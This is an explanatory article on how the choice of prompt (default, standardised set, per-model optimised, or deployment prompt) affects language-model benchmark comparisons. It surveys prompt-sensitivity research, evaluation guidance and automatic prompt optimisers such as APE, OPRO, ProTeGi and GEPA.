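# Comparing language models with optimised prompts and with default prompts

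## Why the prompt matters when models are compared

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and public bodies use the scores to choose between models or to judge what a model can do. A language model takes in text and produces text, so somebody has to write the words that surround each question, such as a description of the task, the format for the answer, and perhaps a few solved examples. The prompt consists of these words and the question.

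Most benchmarks use the same prompt template for every model as an experimental control, but the same wording affects models differently. A template that suits one model can greatly lower another's score, and the ranking then reflects the choice of template as well as the models' ability. An evaluator can instead tune a prompt to each model or test every model on several prompts, but either choice changes what the score means.

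### From test question to score

A benchmark run repeats one small procedure many times. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects. The question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. Software inserts the question and its options into a prompt template, a piece of text with gaps for them. This template opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." A different question follows, about the membrane around the lungs, with four options and the correct letter. Then comes the homeostasis question with its options, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:".

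The model continues the text. In this example the settings limit it to one token (a word or part of a word), so the response should be a single letter. The scorer, the program or judging model that turns a response into a mark, compares the letter with the answer key and gives 1 for D and 0 for anything else. The model's accuracy is its average mark over all items.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, divide a full prompt into four parts:

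- The system prompt sets the model's general role. The anatomy prompt has none, but chat models often get one: OpenAI's *simple evals*, a small library of tests, gives several GPT models the line "You are a helpful assistant."
- The instruction describes the task. It may also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique that researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.
- Exemplars are worked examples that come before the question, like the one about the lungs. A prompt without exemplars is "zero-shot" and a prompt with some is "few-shot".
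- The query is the item itself.

The prompt for a query x is P(x) = I + E + x, where I is the system prompt and instruction together, E is the exemplars, and + means joining pieces of text. Only x changes from item to item. The template also fixes formatting, such as line breaks, colons, capital letters, and whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers.

A few words in a prompt can change whether a correct answer is marked correct. Sadjoli and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Tom has 50 trees, plants ten a year and cuts down two a year, and after ten years 30% of the trees die, which leaves 91. The starting instruction was "As an expert problem solver solve step by step the following mathematical questions." The model solved the problem correctly and ended by stating that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years. But the scorer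 takes the last whole number in a response as the answer, so it took 10 and marked the response wrong. A tuned version of the instruction told the model, among other things, to "Highlight the final answer prominently at the end of your response." The new response ended in 91 and was marked correct. The arithmetic was right both times, so the scores on this item differed only because of where the model put the answer.

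### Two scores for the same model

Write M for the model, x_1 to x_n for the items, y_1 to y_n for the reference answers and J for the scorer. If every model gets the same template P, the score of model M is its mean mark:

S(M, P) = (1/n) · Σ J(y_i, M(P(x_i)))

Here P is the default prompt, the one fixed template that a benchmark gives to every model. The evaluator computes S(M, P) for each model and declares the highest the winner. Sadjoli and colleagues change one symbol. They replace P with P_M, an optimised prompt, which a search has chosen because it raised this particular model's score on this particular task:

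S(M, P_M) = (1/n) · Σ J(y_i, M(P_M(x_i)))

The items and the scorer stay the same. To find P_M, the evaluator runs a prompt optimiser, an algorithm that proposes prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best. Often a second language model, the optimiser model, writes or criticises the candidate prompts. The search budget is the amount of resources the evaluator uses for the search, measured in candidates, examples, tokens or dollars. The examples that guide the search form the tuning set. The x_i in the formula should come from a separate evaluation set, because a prompt chosen for doing well on certain questions will tend to look better on those questions than it really is.

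The two formulas can give different winners. Suppose model A leads model B by d points under the default prompt, and tuning adds g_A points to A and g_B points to B. Then B scores higher after tuning exactly when g_B − g_A is larger than d. If tuning added the same number of points to every model, it would be unnecessary for anyone who only wanted to choose between them.

Liang and colleagues ran into such a case in 2022, without any search. They put the multiple-choice science questions of a test called OpenbookQA to six models in three ways. In the joint method the prompt shows all the options and the model names a letter, as in an exam. In the separate method the software attaches each option to the question in turn and checks which one the model finds most probable. The calibrated version of the separate method also corrects for how probable the option is when it stands alone. These are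 the accuracies of two of the models, OPT from Meta and an early model from Anthropic, in per cent:

| Method | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM (52B) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6 | 55.8 | OPT by 2.8 |
| Separate | 44.6 | 44.4 | OPT by 0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9 | 69.6 | Anthropic-LM by 38.7 |
| Each model's best method | 58.6 | 69.6 | Anthropic-LM by 11.0 |

Depending on the comparison, the smaller model is slightly worse, about equal, far better or clearly better. The example is not a pure test of wording, because the separate methods use probabilities rather than a written reply. Taking the best of three results on the reported items is also only a rough substitute for tuning. Still, Liang and colleagues saw that the example mattered for their own project, and wrote that it raises fundamental questions about "the sense in which uniform standardization is fair". Sadjoli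 and colleagues, and Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, have since run experiments with a real prompt search and confirmed that rankings do change.

A standardised prompt set is a middle course between giving all models one prompt and giving each model its own. Every model faces the same several fixed prompts, and the results are summarised across them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares 15 small open models in this way. It combines four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the answer options, and every model answers every item under all 16 configurations. The paper also sets a rule, which the table above supports, that a ranking of models must name its prompt setting. A general name for that setting is the prompting condition, the rule that decides which prompt or prompts each model receives in a comparison.

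### The dispute over generic prompts

Before Liang and colleagues built the HELM benchmark, language models had no common test conditions. The average model had published results on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. Even when two models had been tested on the same task, one might have had extra training on it while the other was only prompted. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, which raised the coverage to 96%. They wanted to measure the language model itself rather than a system built around it for one task, so they had to keep the prompting procedure constant.

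They also chose plain prompts deliberately, to steer developers towards models that "respond robustly to direct natural language, rather than requiring model-specific incantations". They treat the prompt "as user behavior". It stands in for what an ordinary person would type, and a good model should cope with it, as other good models do. The implied argument is that scoring each model with its best prompt on a leaderboard would give developers less reason to build models that work well with plain prompts.

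HELM acknowledges that more elaborate prompting would surely produce stronger results and might lead to qualitatively different findings. It also notes that one of the models it tested, T0++, was designed for zero-shot use but was evaluated with five examples in the prompt. It recommends that developers declare how their models should be evaluated, which conflicts slightly with its preference for models that need no special handling.

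OpenAI reached a similar practice by way of realism. Its library favours zero-shot, chain-of-thought prompts with simple instructions, on the ground that these better reflect performance in realistic usage. It describes few-shot prompts and role-playing openers ("You are an expert software programmer...") as carryovers from testing models that were worse at following instructions. Even here the prompts were not quite identical. The o-series reasoning models did not support a system prompt, so they went without the line that the GPT models received. (OpenAI stopped adding new models to the library in July 2025.)

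Research in 2023 and 2024 made the default prompt look less neutral by studying prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's score varies between prompts that ask for the same thing. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering. Over 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and the worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest reported gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The formats that helped one model were only weakly related to those that helped another. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, varied one grammatical feature at a time and found that swapping "may" for "might" in questions about film reviews lowered one model's score from 82% to 66%. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues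 (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. All these models are now old, and the size of the effect is in dispute. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attributed much of it to rigid scoring methods, while *Brittlebench* (2026) still found enough variation among frontier models to reorder leaderboards.

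These findings weaken the claim that a shared prompt controls for prompting, because the same words can suit one model better than another. Leidinger and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Cao and colleagues with the point that models respond differently to a given prompt because they learn from different training data, so using the same prompt does not make the comparison direct. By August 2026 this was close to being generally accepted. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) lists as already known that a prompt optimised for one model is suboptimal on another.

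Sadjoli and colleagues state a further objection, from people who build applications. Four of the five authors work at the business software company SAP, and the fifth, Yifan Mai of Stanford, is also an author of HELM. They call HELM's approach "model-centric" and their own "application-centric". When a firm builds a product to extract data from delivery notes, one of the tasks they test, its engineers write the prompt and can revise it until the product works. Its customers need never see the prompt. The prompt is therefore part of the product, and a firm that compares models using a prompt it would never ship is testing products it wouldn't build.

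For this firm the objection seems decisive. It is much weaker against HELM's reasoning about an assistant that millions of people address in their own words, because those people will not run a prompt optimiser first. A tuned score also depends on both the model and the prompt search, so a poor search can result in too low a score for a good model. Mizrahi and colleagues drew about the right distinction in 2024, when they proposed that model developers look at robustness across many instructions, and that developers of a specific application compare models using the instruction that works best for each model.

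Official guidance now takes much the same view. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats grading responses separately from producing them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do is called capability elicitation. NAAIMES adds that evaluators should bring out an ability as far as the purpose of the test requires, which need not be the model's upper limit.

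Two standard terms from measurement theory help show where the disagreement lies. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The problem about Tom's trees lacked it under the first prompt, because a model that could do the sum got no mark. External validity is whether a result holds in real use. A score from a default prompt may have high external validity for a public chatbot but very little for the firm with the delivery notes, while the reverse may be true of a score from an optimised prompt.

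## Choosing which prompts the comparison should use

The firm with the delivery notes and the company behind a public chatbot need different prompting conditions because different people write their prompts and put different amounts of work into them. Most comparisons use one of four conditions: a default prompt for every model, a standardised prompt set, a separately optimised prompt for each model, or the prompt of the intended deployment.

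### What each condition measures

A default prompt shows how the models compare under one particular wording. That suits anyone who maintains a leaderboard or follows progress over several years, since a later evaluator can test a new model with the same template in a single pass through the items. The strongest objection is that many other wordings would have served just as well, and one of them might have put a different model first.

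A standardised prompt set shows how well each model performs across a range of wordings. Model developers need to know this, and so does the chatbot company, which cannot control what its customers type. However, the prompts in the set may not resemble real ones. If a language model wrote them, for example, customers' actual requests may be shorter, vaguer or misspelt, and the average score may not reflect performance on those requests.

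Optimised prompts show what each model can do after someone has tuned its prompt. This is useful to application builders who plan to tune their prompts anyway, and to safety testers who need to know what a skilled and patient user could get out of a model. But if one model scores lower than another after tuning, it may be the weaker model, or the search may have missed its good prompts, and the two scores alone cannot show which.

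The deployment prompt is the text that a finished product will send to the model. A firm that has already written this prompt can run each candidate model with it and count the errors. This answers the narrowest of the four questions, and probably the one the firm cares about most. The main objection is that the test tends to favour the model already in use, because engineers tend to write a prompt while looking at that model's output. If the firm would rewrite the prompt after switching, it should also do so before the test, which then compares optimised prompts on the firm's own task.

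### Three prompts and two winners

The choice of prompts can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, an evaluator gives two models the same three prompts, the first of which is the benchmark's default. Model A scores 70, 72 and 74, and Model B scores 60, 71 and 82.

| Summary | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 70 | 60 | A by 10 |
| Mean | 72 | 71 | A by 1 |
| Worst prompt | 70 | 60 | A by 10 |
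| Best prompt | 74 | 82 | B by 8 |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 4 | 22 | A is steadier |

The mean is the score a user can expect if their wording is a random draw from the set. The worst score matters to someone who cannot choose the wording and must avoid a bad result. The best score matters to someone who will try all three prompts on a tuning set and keep the best one, which is a very small prompt search. The spread does not rank the models by ability, but it shows that B's result on any one prompt is a poor guide to its result on another.

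A small change to the prompt set can reverse A's lead on the mean. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth prompt that is nearly a copy of the third and yields the same scores. A's mean rises to 72.5 and B's to 73.75, so B now leads, although neither model has changed and the new prompt has added no information. Any average over prompts depends on how much each kind of wording counts, and most evaluators set those weights by accident when they assemble the set.

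Best and worst scores have a different weakness because they depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried. Extra prompts can raise the best score or lower the worst, but never the reverse, so the worst score from three prompts isn't comparable with the worst from a hundred. Quantiles avoid most of this problem. The 5th percentile over 100 prompts is roughly the score that 95 of them reach, and it stays about the same if the evaluator doubles the set with prompts of the same kind. Three prompts are too few to give a useful 5th percentile.

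Mizrahi and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that model developers and application developers should look at different summaries, turned the proposal into metrics. Their maximum performance is the score on the best instruction, and their average performance is the mean over all instructions. Two further metrics combine these, with scores written as fractions of 1:

Saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

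Combined performance score = saturation × maximum

Saturation is close to 1 when a model does nearly as well on an ordinary instruction as on its best one. A has a saturation of 1 − (0.74 − 0.72) = 0.98, and B has 1 − (0.82 − 0.71) = 0.89. The combined scores are 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.725 for A and 0.89 × 0.82 = 0.730 for B, so B scores half a point higher. The combined score may help someone choosing one model for a variety of applications. It is less helpful to a buyer with a single use than the two numbers it combines, because it hides the main difference between these models, which is that B is much better with the right prompt and much worse with the wrong one.

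### Estimating scores over many prompts

Large prompt sets take a lot of compute. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million responses from every model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that needs only a small fraction of these responses.

Picture a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each item. The evaluator runs the model on a scattered sample of the cells, and PromptEval fits a formula to the resulting marks:

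Probability of a correct answer to item j under prompt i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i stands for how well prompt i works with this model, and β_j for how hard item j is. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of a correct answer, and when θ_i is larger by 1 the chance is 73%. Each result in a row helps estimate the same θ_i, and each result in a column helps estimate the same β_j, so PromptEval needs only a few of each. It can also use features of the prompt's text to help estimate θ_i for a prompt that has few results. It then keeps the real marks, fills the empty cells with predicted probabilities and averages each row to estimate that prompt's score. The evaluator can then calculate the mean and quantiles of these scores. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates using only as many evaluations as two ordinary single-prompt runs,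 or 2% of the full table.

The formula treats a prompt as better or worse for all items alike. If a template helps with arithmetic and hurts with law, a single θ cannot represent both effects. Some of the resulting errors should cancel when scores are averaged over a broad exam, so PromptEval is better suited to describing a whole distribution than to explaining why one prompt beat another on one type of question.

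*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of how many prompts are enough. It treats a model's score as a random quantity that varies over rewordings with the same meaning, and estimates how many rewordings an evaluator must sample to get a trustworthy summary. Even among five models then at the frontier, it found substantial prompt sensitivity, including in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

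### Paraphrases and contradictory verdicts

All of these methods need a score for each response. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog, often have no answer key, so many evaluators ask a judging model which of two responses is better. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking of the three agrees with all its verdicts.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, used rewordings to reduce these contradictions. They took the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation with ten questions in each of eight categories, and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty models answered all five versions of each question. Two judges, GPT-5 and a smaller open model, M-Prometheus-14B, then compared all 190 pairs of models on every version. Each judge's results for a version formed a comparison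 graph, with a point for each model and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. This gave 400 graphs per judge.

Huang and colleagues then counted the short cycles in each graph, meaning loops of three or four models like the one above, and ignored loops that consisted only of ties. Each category had 50 graphs, and the main method kept the 25 with the fewest cycles. Finally, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, to the remaining verdicts and ranked the language models by the strengths it produced. It gives each language model i a strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

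To check the rankings, they measured the distance to a ranking derived from the public Arena leaderboard, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse order. These are the averages over the eight categories:

| Verdicts used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per question | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Wordings with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |

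Paraphrasing helped a little and filtering helped somewhat more. The overall improvement was modest and uneven. With GPT-5 as judge, it corresponds to a rise in rank correlation from about 0.85 to 0.89. In the humanities category, filtering made GPT-5's ranking worse (0.061 against 0.044 with all wordings), and for writing tasks M-Prometheus did best with a single wording. The choice to keep 25 graphs also calls for some caution, because Huang and colleagues defend it partly by showing that 25 gives close to the lowest distance from the Arena ranking, which they also use to judge success. They also give a rule that sets the number without using Arena, and the result ranges from 10 to 40 depending on the category and the judge.

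A theorem in the paper gives some reason to expect filtering to help. Suppose n models have a true order, and each verdict is independently correct with probability ½ + p. For large n, a majority vote over the graphs recovers the true order once the number of graphs exceeds about 4 · log n / log(1/(1 − 4p²)). If every graph is free of three-model cycles, half as many graphs suffice. For 20 models and verdicts that are right 70% of the time, the formula gives about 69 graphs without the filter and 34 with it. But under those assumptions, a graph of 20 models would almost never be free of cycles, which is presumably why the practical method keeps the least contradictory half instead.

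A ranking can have fewer contradictions and still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer response would produce no cycles, and Huang and colleagues accordingly describe their filter as a check on internal consistency, not a guarantee of validity. The filter also leaves out many of the wordings on which the models behave erratically, whereas a mean over paraphrases covers every wording in the set. The filtered ranking may be a better estimate of some general order of quality, but it is less informative about how the models will perform for a customer who uses one of the discarded wordings.

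### Official guidance on comparability

Official guidance mostly leaves evaluators to choose between optimised and default prompts. NAAIMES completed its guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance requires comparable scoring in every case, but how strictly evaluators standardise the prompts can depend on the evaluation's goal.

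The rule on scoring is sound but not sufficient. A shared scorer still marked the correct answer about Tom's trees wrong. With a scorer that strict, a shared prompt that doesn't mention the answer format favours whichever model happens to end its responses with the answer.

As a case for holding prompts constant, NAAIMES gives a test of "whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model", which is really a question about a prompt. The guidance has no explicit advice for the commonest case, a leaderboard whose readers simply want to know which model is better. It is clearer about deployment: a test for a customer-facing application should approximate the prompt format and style of interaction in real use. It also links summaries to purposes, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. (If the test measures a dangerous ability, the worst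 case for the public is the model's highest score, so B's 82 would be the number to worry about.)

The American counterpart is AI 800-2, from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft. The NAAIMES guidance cited it as a draft in July, and in early December the announcements from NIST's AI centre included two related documents, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-2.

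*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. NAAIMES adopts the first three as principles and makes the fourth a separate stage of experiments, called capability elicitation. Both the draft and NAAIMES thus allow for a conflict between comparability and getting the best out of each model. Their agreement should count as roughly one opinion, though, because NAAIMES describes its principles as guided by the NIST draft, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the network's preliminary consensus reflected NIST's own work.

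The Princeton researchers think the draft underrates prompt sensitivity. They tested 14 frontier models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often handled real technical failures well, such as a service timing out, but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers therefore want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle, and evaluators to rephrase instructions systematically and report how much the results change. They call their findings preliminary, and the evidence comes from a small number of benchmarks. Still, it suggests that evaluators should report the spread of results over a prompt set as well as the mean, even for recent models, and especially where an agent acts without a person checking its work.

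### Equal prompts or an equal chance to find a good one

Evaluators often defend their choice of prompts as fair, but they disagree about whether fairness means giving every model the same prompt or making the same effort to find a good prompt for each model.

Even when all models receive the same prompt, the choice of prompt can decide which model wins. In the example of A and B, A wins by 10 points if both receive the first prompt, and B wins by 8 if both receive the third. This undermines the argument for equal prompts, which is that any difference in scores must come from the models because the evaluator gives none of them special help. Both comparisons use equal prompts, so the evaluator needs some other reason to choose between them. A shared prompt does give some protection against favouritism, but only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results. NAAIMES lists preregistration,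 which means fixing the method before collecting data, as best practice in evaluation. Without it, a shared prompt protects very little, because an evaluator who wanted B to win could try all three prompts and publish the third as "the same prompt for everyone".

Equal opportunity deals with this by letting each model use whichever prompt suits it, but the winner can then depend on the size of the search budget, even when both models get the same budget. If a search tries the three prompts in order and keeps the best for each model, a budget of two candidates gives A 72 and B 71, while a budget of three gives A 74 and B 82. Even a large budget may favour one model if the optimiser model tends to write prompts in a style that model follows more easily.

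Another objection, which led HELM to choose plain prompts, is that models ought to work without special wording. Equal opportunity does not penalise B for scoring 60 with the default prompt. That seems right for the delivery-note firm, which has to find a good prompt only once and can then use it for every document, but wrong for the chatbot company, whose customers would see B perform at 60 as well as at 82.

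So neither idea of fairness can replace the decision about what the comparison is for. Once an evaluator has made that decision, fairness only requires that they not favour a model within the chosen condition. The choice is hardest for a public leaderboard, because it serves both kinds of reader. It should print two scores for each model, 70 and 74 for A and 60 and 82 for B, so that readers can pick the column that matches how they will use the model.

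## How a prompt is optimised for a model

To report a model's best score next to its default score, an evaluator has to find the prompt that produces it. Prompt optimisers automate this search, and nearly all of them repeat the same loop:

1. Start from a base prompt, such as the benchmark's default.
2. Propose new prompts, usually by asking an optimiser model to write them.
3. Run the model under test with each candidate on some tuning items, and score the responses.
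4. Keep the best candidate or candidates.
5. Return to step 2 until the search budget runs out, then output the best prompt found.

If C is the set of prompts that the search has tried, and the tuning set has m items, the result is

P_M = the prompt P in C with the highest (1/m) · Σ J(y_j, M(P(x_j)))

An optimised prompt is only the best of those tried. The optimisation loop doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet.

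Step 3, scoring the candidates, uses most of the model calls. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran a plain optimiser that wrote 20 candidate prompts for one task and scored each on 50 items. This took 1,020 calls, 20 to write the prompts and 1,000 to score them. The main families of optimiser differ mostly in step 2, in the information they give the optimiser model before it writes the next candidate.

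Many methods also split the tuning set. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the optimiser had 100, 200 or 300 examples with known answers. It used mistakes on one half to revise the prompt and kept the revision with the highest accuracy on the other half. The search stopped after three rounds.

### Proposals from examples and past scores

The simplest family of methods generates prompts and selects among them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced the best-known version, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives the optimiser model a few inputs with their correct outputs, and the model generates an instruction that could link them. Given "hot, cold" and "up, down", it might generate "Write the opposite." APE collects many of these instructions and scores them all on a small random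 part of the tuning set. It then drops the low-scoring ones and tests the rest on more items.

On 24 simple language tasks with OpenAI's InstructGPT, APE's instructions scored an average of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for human-written ones. Both averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating the loop with variations on the best instructions. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so APE runs the loop only once by default.

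OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) shows the optimiser model how earlier prompts scored. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues gave the model the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with three sample questions, and asked for a new prompt that would score higher. They repeated the request eight times in each round.

One run tuned a short opening phrase for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. It scored candidates on 3.5% of the training questions, or about 260. The base phrase, "Let's solve the problem", had an accuracy of 60.5%. Round 4 produced "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), round 5 "Let's calculate our way to the solution!" (73.9%), and round 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). The best phrase, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came in round 107 and scored 80.2%. Each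 round takes about 2,100 responses, so the last gain of two percentage points took roughly 200,000 responses.

On the test questions, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". These scores would have been hard to predict from the meaning of the phrases, which is why optimisers measure each candidate instead of asking a model which one looks best. PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions, so a current model's scores would probably vary less with the wording.

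### Criticism as a guide

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProTeGi, an optimiser that works from a prompt's mistakes, because a score alone doesn't show why a prompt is bad. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of tuning items and groups the wrong answers in fours. For each group, the optimiser model gives four reasons the prompt could have caused the errors. It then rewrites the prompt to fix each problem and paraphrases the results to get more candidates.

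ProTeGi can't afford to score every candidate on every item. It treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts, and gives the next few items to the candidate with the highest value of

Q + c · √(log t / N)

Here Q is the candidate prompt's estimated score so far, N is the number of items it has received, t is the number of the current step, and c sets how strongly the search favours candidates that have received few items. A candidate can therefore get more items either because it has scored well or because it has received few so far. The best four candidates advance to the next round.

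In one example, the base prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" and the model wrongly flagged a bitter comment about the sentence given for a crime against Muslims. The criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The new prompt asked whether the text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. Another revision mistakenly changed the task. The original task was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its own rules, and the model had missed a request for child-grooming techniques. The optimiser model rewrote the prompt to ask only about child grooming. The scoring step exists partly to discard revisions like this one.

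Across four classification tasks with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average, and performance on all four peaked after about three rounds.

Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a gradient, after the quantity that gives the direction in which to adjust a network's weights during training. TextGrad, a later software package, extends the analogy to systems that call a model several times. It turns feedback on the final answer into feedback on each earlier step, and then on the prompt for that step.

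The gradient analogy is a poor guide to how these methods work. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. If criticism behaved like a gradient, a wrong answer key should make the prompt worse. They gave the optimiser wrong keys and found no significant loss in performance on any of the three tasks. After a hundred updates on the same 30 items, the score on those items was about the same as after ten.

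Melcer and colleagues attribute this to the content of the optimised prompts, which mostly give general advice, such as to reason in steps or to keep the answer short enough, and contain few lessons from particular questions. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer, which helped because the model was answering "unknown" far too often. The experiment was much better at detecting harm when the optimiser accepted every revision without checking it. For the version that checks each revision first, which is closer to what an evaluator would use, they ran only five trials per setting, and each comparison had about a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect.

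### Searching for exemplars

An optimiser can also keep the instruction fixed and search for good exemplars. Aali and colleagues describe two such methods from DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls.

Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS) has the model write its own exemplars. It runs the model on tuning questions and keeps the responses that score well. Then it puts random sets of these solved questions into the prompt and measures each set's accuracy on other questions. Aali and colleagues allowed up to three exemplars in each prompt and tried 16 sets. BFRS needs at least 50 examples, a reliable scorer, and a model that already gets some questions right, since otherwise there are no good responses to use as exemplars.

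MIPROv2 searches over instructions and exemplars together. It collects exemplars in the same way, and an optimiser model writes instructions from a summary of the data, the structure of the program and the results of earlier trials. Ten instructions and ten sets of exemplars would give 100 combinations, which is usually too many to test properly. So MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the combinations it has tried, predicts which untried ones are likely to score well, and tests those next. If an instruction has scored well with two sets of exemplars, later trials will tend to pair it with other sets. Aali and colleagues ran MIPROv2 for 13 trials and said it needs at least 200 examples.

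### Two rounds of GEPA

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines detailed criticism with an unusual rule about which prompts to keep. An optimiser model reads a full record of what happened on a few items, including the reasoning, any tool use, and messages from the scorer, such as the error that made a piece of code fail. It then uses this record to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same items, GEPA tests it on a separate part of the tuning set, used only to choose between candidates.

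Suppose the firm with the delivery notes wants a model to extract each delivery date in the form 2026-03-04. It uses five notes to choose between prompts. Notes 1 and 2 each have one date, already in the right form. Notes 3 and 4 each have one date written in words, and note 5 has both an order date and a delivery date.

The base prompt is "Give the delivery date." It gets notes 1 and 2 right. In the first round, GEPA runs the prompt on three other notes, and it fails on two because the model copies dates such as "4 March 2026". The optimiser model reads these failures and writes "Give the delivery date as YYYY-MM-DD." The new prompt gets all three notes right, so GEPA tests it on the five notes, and it gets four right.

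In the second round, GEPA starts from the new prompt and draws three more notes. The model gets only one right, because it returns the order date for the other two. The optimiser model then writes "Ignore order dates. Give the date on which the goods arrive." With this prompt, the model gets two of the three right, but the prompt no longer includes the instruction about the format.

| Prompt | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 | Score |
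|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

GEPA keeps every prompt that is best or tied for best on at least one item, unless another prompt does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. This rule removes the base prompt but keeps the round 2 prompt, the only one that solves note 5. An optimiser that kept only the prompt with the highest average would discard it. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, in proportion to the number of items on which each prompt is best or tied for best. The round 1 prompt has four such items and the round 2 prompt has three, so their chances are 4/7 and 3/7. If the round 2 prompt is picked, the optimiser model may well restore the date format and produce a prompt that scores 100%. So far the search has used 27 runs of the model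 under test and two calls to the optimiser model.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA gained an average of 12.4 points with the rule, 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt so far, and 5.1 when it kept the top four prompts.

### System prompts and whole programs

Most of these methods tune a prompt for one task. SPRIG, which Lechen Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, instead tunes the system prompt for use across many tasks. It builds system prompts from ready-made pieces, then adds, deletes, swaps and rewords pieces, and scores each version on a broad mix of tasks. This could suit a comparison over a large benchmark, because the search runs once per model instead of once for every task.

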